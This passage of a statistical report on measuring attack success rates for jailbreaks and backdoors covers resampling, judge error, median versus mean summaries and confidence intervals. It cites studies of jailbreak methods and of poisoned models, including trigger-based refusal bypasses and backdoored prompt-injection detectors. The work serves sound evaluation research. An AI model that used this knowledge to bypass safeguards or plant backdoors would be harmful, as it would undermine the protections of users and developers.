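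A language model usually samples its answers, so an attacker who meets a refusal can send the same request again. Suppose that each attempt at a request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$P(\text{success within } k) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

For a set of $m$ requests with success probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the expected ASR is the average

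$$\mathrm{ASR}_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

The ASR after several attempts depends on how the $p_i$ vary across requests, as well as on their average. Suppose the average is 10%, so the ASR on the first attempt is also 10%. If every request has $p = 0.1$, ten attempts give an ASR of $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. If one request in ten always succeeds and the rest never do, the ASR is still 10% after ten attempts, or even a thousand. Any other set of requests with the same average has an ASR between 10% and 65% after ten attempts.

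Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 generation settings, and sampled 49 answers to each request under each setting. The share of single answers that succeeded stayed around 20%, except at the highest temperatures (a higher temperature makes the choice of words more random). The share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers began to rise at much lower temperatures. Higher temperatures made success less likely for many requests, but they raised the chance for others from practically zero to a small one, which makes at least one success in 49 answers much more likely.

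The number of attempts can determine which attack looks better. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the older one had only one. If each attempt at a request had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent attempts would succeed 98% of the time. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the new method is better.

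They also tested how often an attacker could succeed without a jailbreak. For one of the Llama 2 models, they sent 160 unmodified requests 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on that model, also counting a request as successful if any of about 50 attempts worked. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Still, a jailbreak should at least beat the plain request when both get 50 attempts.

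The formula assumes independent attempts, but many automated jailbreaks search for a good prompt by using each answer to choose the next attempt. The attempts within one search depend on each other, and a search with a bad start may never recover. For these attacks, $p$ should be the success probability of a complete search, and estimating it requires several searches, each with a new seed.

### Estimating success within *k* attempts

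Suppose a team makes $n$ attempts at a request, $c$ of them succeed, and the team wants to estimate the probability of success within $k \le n$ attempts. Substituting $c/n$ for $p$ in the formula $1-(1-p)^k$ gives an estimate that is too low on average. If every request has $p = 0.1$ and the team makes ten attempts at each, the true rate within ten attempts is 65%, but the estimates average 49%. The formula's curve bends downwards, so an underestimate of $p$ lowers the result by more than an equally large overestimate raises it.

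An unbiased estimate comes from imagining that the team had made only $k$ of its $n$ attempts, chosen at random. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose them, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of these contain only failures. The share of choices with at least one success is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Any $k$ of the $n$ independent attempts are a fair sample of $k$ attempts, so each choice contains a success with probability exactly $1-(1-p)^k$. The average over all choices has the same expected value, which makes the estimator unbiased. (If fewer than $k$ attempts failed, the fraction is zero and the estimate is 100%.)

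For example, suppose 2 of 20 attempts succeed and $k$ is 10. Ten attempts chosen at random miss both successes with probability 10/20 × 9/19, or about 24%, so the estimate is 76%. The obvious approach, $1 - 0.9^{10}$, would give 65%. The team should calculate the estimate for each request and then average. Pooling the attempts on all requests first would hide the difference between many requests that sometimes succeed and a few that always do.

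### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that one can compare two ASRs if the quantities they estimate are meaningful to compare and each ASR validly measures its quantity. To define the quantity, a study has to state what counts as success, which population of requests it targets, and what the attacker can do, including the number of attempts. By this standard, the 89% and the 31% are not comparable, because one counts a success in any of 392 answers and the other counts a success in a single answer.

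Differences in the requests can be harder to notice. Studies often compare a model's ASR across risk categories and conclude that the model is weaker in one of them, although nobody has checked that the requests in each category are equally difficult. The ASR may be higher for adult content than for hate speech because the adult content requests were easier.

Validity can fail even when the definitions match. One widely used set of requests includes ten under "Political Activities" that are supposed to break OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues compared these ten with the policy and found that answering one would clearly break it, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be fine. A published study had reported an ASR above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Repeating the experiment would make that number more precise, but it wouldn't measure how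 often the models break the policy.

Using the same test for both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. If a developer has trained the newer version of a model on the test questions, for instance, the test no longer measures the same thing for both versions.

### How judge errors change the rate

The most common threat to validity is probably the judge. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises (the true positive rate) and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes (the false positive rate). With one answer per request, the expected observed rate is

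$$\text{observed ASR} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

If a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% labels 1,000 answers, of which 20 are real successes, it correctly counts 18 of them but also counts 49 of the 980 failures as successes. The observed rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true 2%, so a safe model looks worse than it is. If 800 of the answers are real successes, the judge counts 720 of them and 10 of the 200 failures. The observed rate is then 73% instead of 80%, which makes a vulnerable model look better than it is.

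It would still rank two systems correctly if its error rates were the same for both, because the observed difference would be the true difference times 0.85 (the TPR minus the FPR). The real problem is a judge whose error rates differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The observed rates are 46% and 60%. These numbers imply the following error rates:

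| | TPR | FPR | Observed ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16% = 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% |

A larger sample would make this 14-point gap look more certain without removing it. Running the judge several times on each answer doesn't help much either, because it averages out random changes of verdict but not a consistent tendency to accept bad answers.

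There are signs that this happens in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. At least one of the judges must have made different errors on the two models, unless the judges were applying different definitions of success. They recommend checking the judge against the intended success criteria separately for each model and each attack. With the error rates from such a check, one can solve the equation for the true rate:

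$$\alpha = \frac{\text{observed ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

This correction applies to single answers. With many attempts, false positives add up, because one is enough to count the request as a success. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers, independently each time, it will count $1-0.99^{50}$, or 39.5%, of requests as successes after 50 attempts even if no answer was harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives this calculation and also tests how much judges and attempts matter in practice.

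### One benchmark with three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) on the same 50 harmful requests, both unmodified and with each of eight jailbreak methods applied. They judged the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A classifier trained on human preferences assigns a risk score. A larger language model, Qwen3-30B, is instructed to check whether the answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

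| | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception (a fictional story) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Mean of all eight methods | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation method ranks first under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under Qwen3-30B. Nguyen and colleagues found that 31 of the 50 Vicuna answers that the classifier's selection step picked only translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a success. The classifier accepts far more translation answers than Qwen3-30B but none of the DeepInception answers, so no judge is simply stricter than the others.

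A second experiment varied the number of attempts on Vicuna, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. Originally, DeepInception had one answer per request and scored 32%, while a rewriting method had five separate searches of up to five rounds and scored 64%. When DeepInception was given five answers per request and rewriting only one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Rewriting also had fewer starting points after the change, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

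They also sent each unmodified request to Llama 2 100 times, at their software's default temperature. With one answer per request, the ASR had been 0% under all three judges. With 100 answers, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3-30B. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

The 50% could reflect a real 0.7% chance of success per answer, if all requests were equally likely to succeed. But a judge that wrongly accepted 0.7% of harmless answers would also reach 50% if it scored all 100. Nguyen and colleagues read through answers and estimated that 42% of requests had at least one real success, which suggests that most of the 50% is real. They describe this check as informal and subjective, and nobody has measured the error rates of their Qwen3-30B judge on these answers.

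They advise researchers to repeat complete runs, from the search for a prompt to the final verdict, and to keep the result for every request so that others can compare methods request by request. They point out that 100 answers within one run are not 100 repetitions of the experiment, because a poor prompt, for example, would affect all 100. They did not repeat their own full experiment, so they present the differences between attacks as observations and do not claim statistical significance. The lack of repetition hardly affects the gap between 96.0% and 2.7%, since they state that all three judges assessed the same answers. The reversal between DeepInception and rewriting is less certain, because each of those four percentages comes from a single run on 50 requests.

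## Should repeated runs be summarised by the median, the mean or an extreme?

The best summary depends on what the reader wants to know, and the choice can change the reported attack success rate by tens of percentage points. The choice matters most when some runs succeed and others fail, because the median can hide the failures. When all runs agree, as they nearly did for the three image backdoors in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, the mean, the median and even the worst run would be almost the same.

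### Who reports a median, and why

A simple way to handle randomness is to repeat the attack with several randomly drawn triggers or seeds and report the median ASR. Few papers seem to do exactly this, and those that come close give little explanation.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, use the median for some experiments and the mean for others. For the experiments summarised by a median, they fine-tuned the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger of three Latin-sounding words followed them. They varied the number of poisoned and clean examples, and their plots highlight the median of five experiments at each point. All of these experiments used the same trigger, so the median is over fine-tuning runs, not triggers. They don't explain why they chose the median.

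Souly and colleagues also trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and three seeds for each of 24 configurations. Because the backdoor makes these models produce gibberish, the team did not compute an ASR but measured how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is. The plots show the mean of the three seeds, with shading from the lowest to the highest. In a third group of experiments, which continued the training of an existing model, one plot shows 95% confidence intervals over three seeds, so a band around a line means different things in different figures of the paper.

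The number of runs is not always clear either. The GPT-3.5-turbo fine-tuning experiments included a backdoor that makes the model answer in German. The caption mentions a median of five experiments, but the appendix describes only one to three runs per point for this backdoor, with the third added where results varied most. The median of two runs is the same as their mean, so it is just as sensitive to a bad run.

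*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting backdoors, comes closer to redrawing the attack. The researchers searched for image patches that fool a finished model, and repeated the search five times per model, with different seeds and random source classes, to measure variability. They plot the median next to the maximum. For small patches in the background of the image, the median attack typically had an ASR below 20%, but the plot of the maximum shows that some attacks on certain models still did well.

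*Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors Using Control Flow Graphs* (2026) gives both the mean and the median of three trials. The two are usually within a few points of each other. Where they differ more, the paper attributes the lower mean to a likely outlier. But that trial is a third of the evidence and may show that the attack sometimes works less well.

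Papers that draw new triggers or targets tend to report means. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) averages over 20 trials, each with a randomly chosen trigger and a separately trained model. It calls random sampling crucial for estimating average performance, because poisoning generally works better between related classes. *Winter Soldier* (2025), which hides secret prompts and responses in a language model's training data, averages over four secrets drawn for each experiment.

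### What the median does well

A good reason to use the median is that one very bad run has little effect on it. Take the five invented success rates from the beginning of this report, 92%, 88%, 85%, 81% and 54%. If the worst run had scored 0%, the mean would fall from 80% to 69.2%, but the median would stay at 85%. The median would fall to the level of a failed run only if at least three of the five runs failed.

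The median is little affected by a few failed runs. This is useful if runs can fail for reasons unrelated to the attack, such as a corrupted file or a crash during training. It is less useful if a run failed because the model did not learn the backdoor, which is a genuine result of the experiment. A team that finds a crash should repeat the run and report the crash rather than rely on the median, which can also hide genuine failures.

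The median also suits skewed data, because a few poor runs can pull the mean well below the typical run. In the Sleeper Agent experiment with a mean ASR of 85%, the median was above 95%, which better describes a typical trial.

The median is somewhat less precise than the mean when the runs follow a bell curve. With five runs, its standard error is about 20% larger than the mean's, and it takes about seven runs to estimate the median as precisely as five runs estimate the mean. This modest loss of precision would not be a strong reason to avoid the median if failed runs were rare accidents.

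### When some runs fail completely

Suppose five runs of a backdoor attack give success rates of 3%, 5%, 96%, 98% and 100%. The median is 96% and the mean is 60.4%. No run came close to 60.4%, so the mean doesn't describe a typical run. But the median alone doesn't show that the attack failed twice, since it would still be 96% if those two runs had reached 94% and 95%.

The median is unstable here. If the third run had scored 4% instead of 96%, the median would have dropped from 96% to 5%, while the mean would have dropped from 60.4% to 42%. One failed run barely changes the median when the other runs have similar scores, but can change it a lot when the runs are split almost evenly between success and failure.

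To see how often this happens, suppose that each newly drawn trigger works with probability $p$ and otherwise fails almost completely. The median of five runs is high if at least three triggers work, which has probability

$$P(\text{high median}) = \sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{5-j}.$$

Suppose an attack's success rate is near 100% for a trigger with probability $p$ and near zero otherwise. For $p = 0.6$, the probability that the median of five triggers is near 100% is 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or 68%. For $p = 0.4$, it is 32%. If two teams each tested five triggers with $p = 0.6$, there would be a 43% chance that one team reported a median near 100% and the other a median near zero.

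More runs make the median more stable, but it still doesn't show how often triggers fail. If each trigger works with probability $p = 0.6$, the median of 25 triggers is high 85% of the time. With thousands of triggers it would almost always be high, even though 40% of them fail.

The table compares summaries for 20 invented runs, where each successful run has an ASR of 98% and each failed run 3%. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the runs, so here it leaves out the five lowest and the five highest. It is a compromise between the mean and the median, and some reinforcement learning researchers prefer it when runs are few and noisy.

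| Failed runs out of 20 | Mean | Interquartile mean | Median | Runs above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.5% | 98.0% | 98% | 90% |
| 4 | 79.0% | 98.0% | 98% | 80% |
| 8 | 60.0% | 69.5% | 98% | 60% |
| 12 | 41.0% | 31.5% | 3% | 40% |

The interquartile mean hides failures until they make up more than a quarter of the runs, and the median hides them until they make up half. The interquartile mean is therefore reasonable for reducing the influence of unusually high and low runs, but poor for measuring how often an attack fails. With only five runs, it also needs a rule for dropping 1.25 runs from each end. For the earlier set, dropping one whole run from each end gives 66.3%, and also reducing the weight of the second and fourth runs to three quarters gives 69.3%.

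*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes results like these for a simple baseline backdoor, which the model either learned thoroughly or hardly learned at all. The model learned it only after beginning to overfit the training data, at about 70 passes through the data, so stopping earlier could prevent it entirely. Success there depends mostly on the number of poisons and the length of training, but the seed can also matter near the boundary between success and failure.

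Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found a split among models that were more alike. The study used LoRA adapters, small add-on files that adapt a language model to a particular task. These adapters were meant to detect prompt injections, which are attempts to slip unwanted instructions to a model, but the trigger made the poisoned ones label an injection as harmless. Three poisoned adapters for Llama 3.2 1B had ASRs of about 97%, 90% and 30%, so the median is 90% and the mean is 72%. If the adapters differed only in their seeds, reporting only the median would leave out that one attempt in three mostly failed.

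Reporting a mean and a standard deviation doesn't fully solve the problem when there are so few runs. For another model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Lelle trained three adapters with 22 poisoned examples each and reports a mean ASR of 68.9% with a standard deviation of 21.7 points. Those figures fit two good runs and a bad one, or two mediocre runs and a very good one, so the median could be anywhere from the mid-fifties to the low eighties. Listing the three individual rates would remove this ambiguity and take up hardly any more space.

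The median is a poor summary for targeted poisoning, where each run scores either 0% or 100%. An attack that succeeded in 92 of 100 runs would have a median of 100%, and so would one that succeeded in 51. The mean is the natural summary because it equals the share of runs that succeeded.

### How uncertain is a median?

The lowest and highest runs give a simple range for the median, without assuming a bell curve. Let $M$ be the true median, meaning the ASR that half of all possible runs would fall below. Each run has a 50% chance of landing above $M$. The range from the lowest to the highest run misses $M$ only if all $n$ runs land above it or all land below it. Each of these has probability $(1/2)^n$, so for independent runs

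$$P(\text{lowest} \le M \le \text{highest}) = 1 - 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n}.$$

The range from the lowest to the highest result contains the true median with probability 93.75% for five independent runs and 96.9% for six. A team that wants a 95% interval for the median therefore needs at least six runs. Exact ties between runs can raise these probabilities but not lower them.

For the five rates from 54% to 92%, the interval for the median is 54% to 92%. The textbook interval for their mean, 61% to 99%, is about as wide but assumes that the rates follow a bell curve. For the set with two failures, the interval for the median is 3% to 100%. That range is almost uninformative, but it conveys the uncertainty much better than a median of 96% alone. The textbook interval for the mean of that set would be −4% to 124%, which includes impossible rates.

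With more runs, the extremes become unnecessarily wide, and one can move inwards. The range from the $r$-th lowest to the $r$-th highest run contains the median with probability

$$1 - 2\sum_{i=0}^{r-1}\binom{n}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n},$$

because it misses only if fewer than $r$ runs land on one side of $M$. With ten runs, the second lowest to the second highest gives 97.9%. With 20 runs, the sixth lowest to the sixth highest gives 95.9%.

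Several papers show the lowest and highest of three seeds around a mean. Souly and colleagues do this for their pretraining results, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) does it for success on a single attempt and within 32 attempts. The range of three independent runs has only a 75% chance of containing the median of the distribution they come from, so it gives less confidence than a 95% interval.

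The range of three runs is even weaker as a prediction. A fourth run from the same procedure is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth, so it has a 50% chance of ranking first or last and therefore landing outside the range of the first three. A new run falls outside the range of $n$ earlier runs with probability $2/(n+1)$, which is still one in three for five runs.

### Comparing and combining medians

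Means are convenient for comparisons because the difference between two means equals the mean of the differences. Medians don't work this way. Suppose that researchers test two attacks with the same three triggers:

| | Attack A | Attack B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger 1 | 40% | 50% | −10 |
| Trigger 2 | 60% | 70% | −10 |
| Trigger 3 | 90% | 10% | +80 |
| Median | 60% | 50% | −10 |
| Mean | 63.3% | 43.3% | +20 |

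When attacks A and B are run with the same three triggers, A can have a median success rate ten points higher than B's even though the median difference is ten points in B's favour. This can happen when B does better with two triggers but fails with the third, which pulls its median below A's. The difference of medians compares the middle result of each attack, and those results can come from different triggers. The median difference is the middle value after the attacks are compared trigger by trigger. Researchers who run both attacks on the same triggers should say which of the two they computed.

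Means are also easier to combine. *Checkerboard* (2026), on image backdoors, calculates the ASR for each source class and averages over the classes. In its tests with several target classes, it then averages the five runs for each target, and then averages over the targets. When every target has five runs, this gives the same number as averaging all the runs at once. Taking the median of each target's five runs and then the median over targets generally gives a different result from the median of all the runs, so a study that uses medians at two levels should state the order in which it takes them.

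### How successful will a random attempt be?

The mean ASR is the chance that an attack succeeds when both the run and the input are chosen at random. If many victims each train a model on poisoned data, and an attacker then shows each model one triggered image, the expected share of successes is the mean ASR. For the set with two failures, that is 60.4%, even though no single model has a success rate close to this. The mean therefore suits estimates of total harm.

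Someone who wants to know how reliably an attack produces a working backdoor needs the share of runs above a threshold. In the same set, three of five runs exceed 80%. Any threshold from 5% up to just below 96% would give the same count, so the choice hardly matters when results fall into two clear groups. It matters much more when results are spread out, because an 80% threshold separates runs as similar as 79% and 81%. Researchers should choose the threshold before they see the results, ideally based on what the attacker needs.

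*Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which examines poisoned instruction-following models, uses a threshold of 60%. In one experiment, five of nine settings reached it. Because the settings differed in the task attacked and the way the poison was written, among other things, this share shows how widely the attack works, not how often it would work if the same setting were repeated. Either kind of share comes from a small number of trials and needs an interval for a proportion.

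### What can an attacker achieve by choosing the best run?

The maximum is relevant if the attacker can train several models, test them and release the best one. Lelle assumes an attacker who controls the whole training procedure, can test an adapter on any input and publishes it on a public hub. This attacker would discard the adapter with a 30% ASR and publish the one with 97%. The maximum overstates the threat from an attacker who can only slip documents into someone else's training data, as in the work of Souly and colleagues, because that attacker doesn't get to choose which training run the developer uses.

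The maximum grows with the number of runs. If $F(x)$ is the probability that a single run scores at most $x$, the best of $n$ independent runs scores at most $x$ with probability $F(x)^n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. If success rates follow a bell curve with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of five runs averages about 72% and the best of 20 averages about 79%. If an attack works with only one trigger in ten, five runs include a working trigger 41% of the time and 20 runs include one 88% of the time. A paper that reports its best result should therefore also report the number of runs, and two maxima are comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

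The number of runs in the study may also differ from the number the attacker can afford. If a study has $n$ runs and the attacker can afford $k$, one can average the maximum over every possible choice of $k$ runs. This is the same idea as the estimate of success within $k$ attempts in the previous section. With the runs sorted from lowest to highest as $x_{(1)}, \dots, x_{(n)}$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{E}[\text{best of } k] = \sum_{i=k}^{n} x_{(i)}\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

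The fraction is the share of choices in which run $i$ is the best. For the runs at 3%, 5%, 96%, 98% and 100%, the expected best result is 60.4% with one training run, 89.1% with two and 99.0% with three. An unreliable attack can therefore be almost as dangerous as a reliable one if training is cheap and the attacker can test the result. Because the best score in any comparison is partly due to luck, the attacker should ideally select a run on one set of inputs and measure it on another.

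### The best setting and the union of all settings

Attackers can also choose among settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that jailbreak papers should report results across settings, not just for the best one. They tested two attacks on the same 100 harmful requests. In PAIR, an attacking model rewrites a request over several rounds. They tested nine settings, which combined three instruction templates with one, two or three rounds. In bijection learning, the attacker teaches the target model a cipher through examples and then sends the request in that cipher. They tested 36 settings, which varied how many letters the cipher changed and how many examples the model received.

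For each attack, they compare the ASR of the best setting with the union coverage, which is the share of requests for which at least one of the tested settings succeeded. If $S(v)$ is the set of requests on which setting $v$ succeeds, $V$ is the set of settings and $P$ is the set of all requests, then

$$\mathrm{UC} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{v \in V} S(v)\right|}{|P|}.$$

| | Mean ASR over settings | Best ASR | Union coverage | Union minus best |
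|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 19 points |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 18 points |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 33 points |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 19 points |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 26 points |

The union exceeded the best setting by 18 to 33 points, so a developer who fixed only the requests that the best setting broke would have missed many others. Union coverage is a sensible measure of which requests are vulnerable to an attacker who tries every setting.

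It is harder to say why the gap is so large. Maple and colleagues conclude that different templates work on different requests. But the union also gives the attacker more attempts, and some of the additional successes may be luck. With a single round of PAIR on Mistral-7B, the three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests. If all requests were equally hard and the attempts were independent, at least one template would succeed on

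$$1 - 0.81 \times 0.83 \times 0.76 \approx 49\%$$

of requests. The actual union was 48%. The results are therefore also consistent with templates that have no particular strengths. To find out, one could run the best template three times and compare its union with the union of the three templates. Like a maximum, union coverage can only grow as researchers add settings, so it too needs to come with the number of attempts.

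Maple and colleagues also propose a variant sensitivity measure, which is the gap between the best and mean ASR as a share of the best:

$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}.$$

One minus the mean success rate divided by the best is zero if all settings perform equally well and close to one if a single setting accounts for nearly all the successes. For bijection learning on Mistral-7B it is 0.80, because the mean is about a fifth of the best.

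The mean in this formula is taken over the settings the researchers chose to test, not over random draws, so each useless setting they add lowers it. The six strongest settings on Mistral-7B all used the same cipher strength, with success rates from 49% to 81%. Over those six, the mean is 65.7% and the measure drops to 0.19. By the paper's definition, that cipher strength leaves all 26 letters unchanged. The 81% may therefore reflect how Mistral-7B responds to almost plain requests more than it reflects the effect of the cipher. A mean over settings is useful only if the settings resemble what attackers would try.

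### What if the attack has to work every time?

For an attacker who gets one chance and must succeed, the relevant summary is the minimum or a low quantile, such as the ASR that 90% of runs exceed. The same applies to a defender who wants a guarantee about the worst model that training might produce.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) includes a repetition requirement in the ASR for jailbreaks. It evaluates each prompt repeatedly, and a parameter from 1 to 10 sets how strict the requirement is. The ASR can drop sharply as this parameter increases, because the stricter requirement removes prompts that had passed by chance. A prompt that works on 90% of independent attempts works ten times in a row only 35% of the time. For a prompt that works half the time, one paper could report an attack success rate of 99.9% by requiring at least one success in ten attempts, while another could report 0.1% by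 requiring ten successes.

Minima vary more between runs than means do. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) trains software agents to find routes across a grid while an attacker tampers with what they observe. It reports how often the agents succeed, so a lower rate is better for the attacker. Across three seeds, the success rate averaged over the attack conditions was 94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%, a range of half a percentage point. The rate in the worst condition was 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%, a range of almost 12 points. Averaging over many conditions evens out chance variation, while the minimum depends only on whichever condition went worst.

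A few runs also provide little information about rare failures. The chance that at least one of $n$ runs is among the worst 10% of possible runs is $1-0.9^n$. This is only 41% for five runs, and reaching 95% takes 29 runs. A high minimum over five runs is therefore weak evidence that an attack always works.

### The worst case over trigger strengths

The minimum is easier to interpret when it covers a fixed list of conditions. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, varied how visible the trigger was in training and in testing. In practice, lighting, distance or image compression can make a trigger fainter than the one the model learned. For a square patch, they varied the opacity from barely visible at 0.2 to completely hiding the part of the picture beneath it at 1.0.

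One of their models, trained on CIFAR-10 with a fully opaque patch, had an ASR of 99.98% when the test patch was also fully opaque. The ASR fell to 84.39% at an opacity of 0.6 and to 9.90% at 0.2, about the rate expected without a backdoor if images from the target class are included. Over the nine opacities from 0.2 to 1.0, the mean is 63%, the median 84% and the minimum 10%. The maximum matters to an attacker who can choose the opacity, and the minimum to one who puts a sticker on a real object and can't control the light.

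Attacks trained with fainter patches were generally more robust to changes in opacity, unless the patch was so faint that the model failed to learn it. Lin and colleagues also trained on a mixture of poisoned images with opacities of 1.0 and 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the worst-case ASR across test opacities was 92.77% for the mixture, compared with 10.61% for the best attack trained at a single opacity. This improvement would not have been visible at full opacity, where many of the single-opacity attacks already score nearly 100%.

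The size of the improvement depends on how faint the faintest test trigger is. In the detailed results for the square patch, a model trained at an opacity of 0.3 never fell below 88.95% for test opacities between 0.2 and 1.0. The 10.61% figure for the best single opacity must therefore come from a different range or set-up, most likely one that includes even fainter test triggers. If an attacker doesn't expect the patch to fade below 0.2, training at 0.3 works almost as well as the mixture.

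## How uncertain is a success rate counted from a limited number of trials?

If an attack succeeds in 92 of 100 independent trials, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 85% to 96%. If it succeeds in all 50 of 50 trials, the interval runs from about 93% to 100%. Calculating these intervals requires only the number of successes and the number of trials, provided each trial either succeeds or fails, as in targeted poisoning with one retrained model per trial. The formula most textbooks teach is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where many attack success rates lie.

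### The standard error of a proportion

Suppose every trial succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so that the average score is $p$. A success lies $1-p$ above this average and a failure lies $p$ below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance, is therefore

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Variances of independent trials add up, so the number of successes in $N$ trials has variance $Np(1-p)$. The success rate is that number divided by $N$, which divides the variance by $N^2$. The standard error is the square root of the result:

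$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

The true $p$ is unknown, so researchers usually substitute the observed rate $\hat{p}$. The feature collision baseline of Schwarzschild and colleagues succeeded in 92 of 100 trials, which gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.92 \times 0.08 / 100}$, or 2.71 percentage points. This matches their reported 92.00 ± 2.71%. At the same success rate, the 30 trials of the original feature collision paper would give a standard error of 5.0 points.

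The 2.71 is one standard error, and a range extending one standard error to either side of the measured rate contains the true rate only about two thirds of the time. The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 86.7% to 97.3%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for reasons explained below, runs from 85.0% to 95.9%.

### Where the textbook interval fails

If all 50 trials succeed, $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$ is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval is 100% ± 0. Three successes in three trials would give the same interval. With only a few failures, the interval extends above 100%. For 47 successes in 50 trials, it is 94% ± 6.6 percentage points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both problems in real results from a language model benchmark with only 20 questions.

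The textbook 95% interval can also be too narrow when it looks reasonable. If an attack's true success rate is 92%, the interval calculated from 100 trials will contain that rate only about 90% of the time. The Wilson interval will contain it 96% of the time.

*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows how erratic the textbook interval's coverage is. With 100 trials, the interval contains a true rate of 10.6% in 95.2% of studies, but a true rate of 10.7% in only 91.1%. Coverage jumps like this because the number of successes has to be a whole number. Six successes give an interval that ends just below 10.7%, so when the true rate rises from 10.6% to 10.7%, the interval from every study with six successes no longer contains it.

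Running more trials doesn't always make the textbook interval more reliable. For an attack that succeeds 0.5% of the time, the interval contains the true rate in 94.5% of studies with 591 trials but in only 79.2% of studies with 592. Textbooks often advise using the interval only if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least five. Brown and colleagues show that even in very large studies that meet this condition, the share of intervals that contain the true rate can fall to 87.5% or below.

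### The benchmark's error bars near 0% and 100%

Schwarzschild and colleagues avoid error bars of zero with a special rule. If there are fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, they set $\hat{p}$ to one half when they calculate the standard error. This gives the largest standard error possible for that number of trials, because $p(1-p)$ is greatest at one half. For 50 trials it is

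$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 7.07 \text{ points}.$$

The convex polytope attack with five poisons succeeded in every trial, so its success rate is reported as 100.00 ± 7.07%. This range extends to an impossible 107%. The rule for the error bar changes only its width and leaves it centred on the observed rate, although the true rate cannot be higher than that.

The rule never understates the standard error, but it can give similar results very different standard errors. In one table, an attack with six successes in 100 trials is reported as 6.0 ± 2.37%, and an attack with five successes as 5.0 ± 5.00%. By the stated rule, five successes should be enough for the ordinary formula, but one half is still used in place of the success rate in the tables. One result for the clean-label backdoor attack, from 50 trials, is reported as 92.00 ± 7.07%, while the ordinary formula would have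 given a standard error of 3.84 points.

### Three intervals for 50 successes in 50 trials

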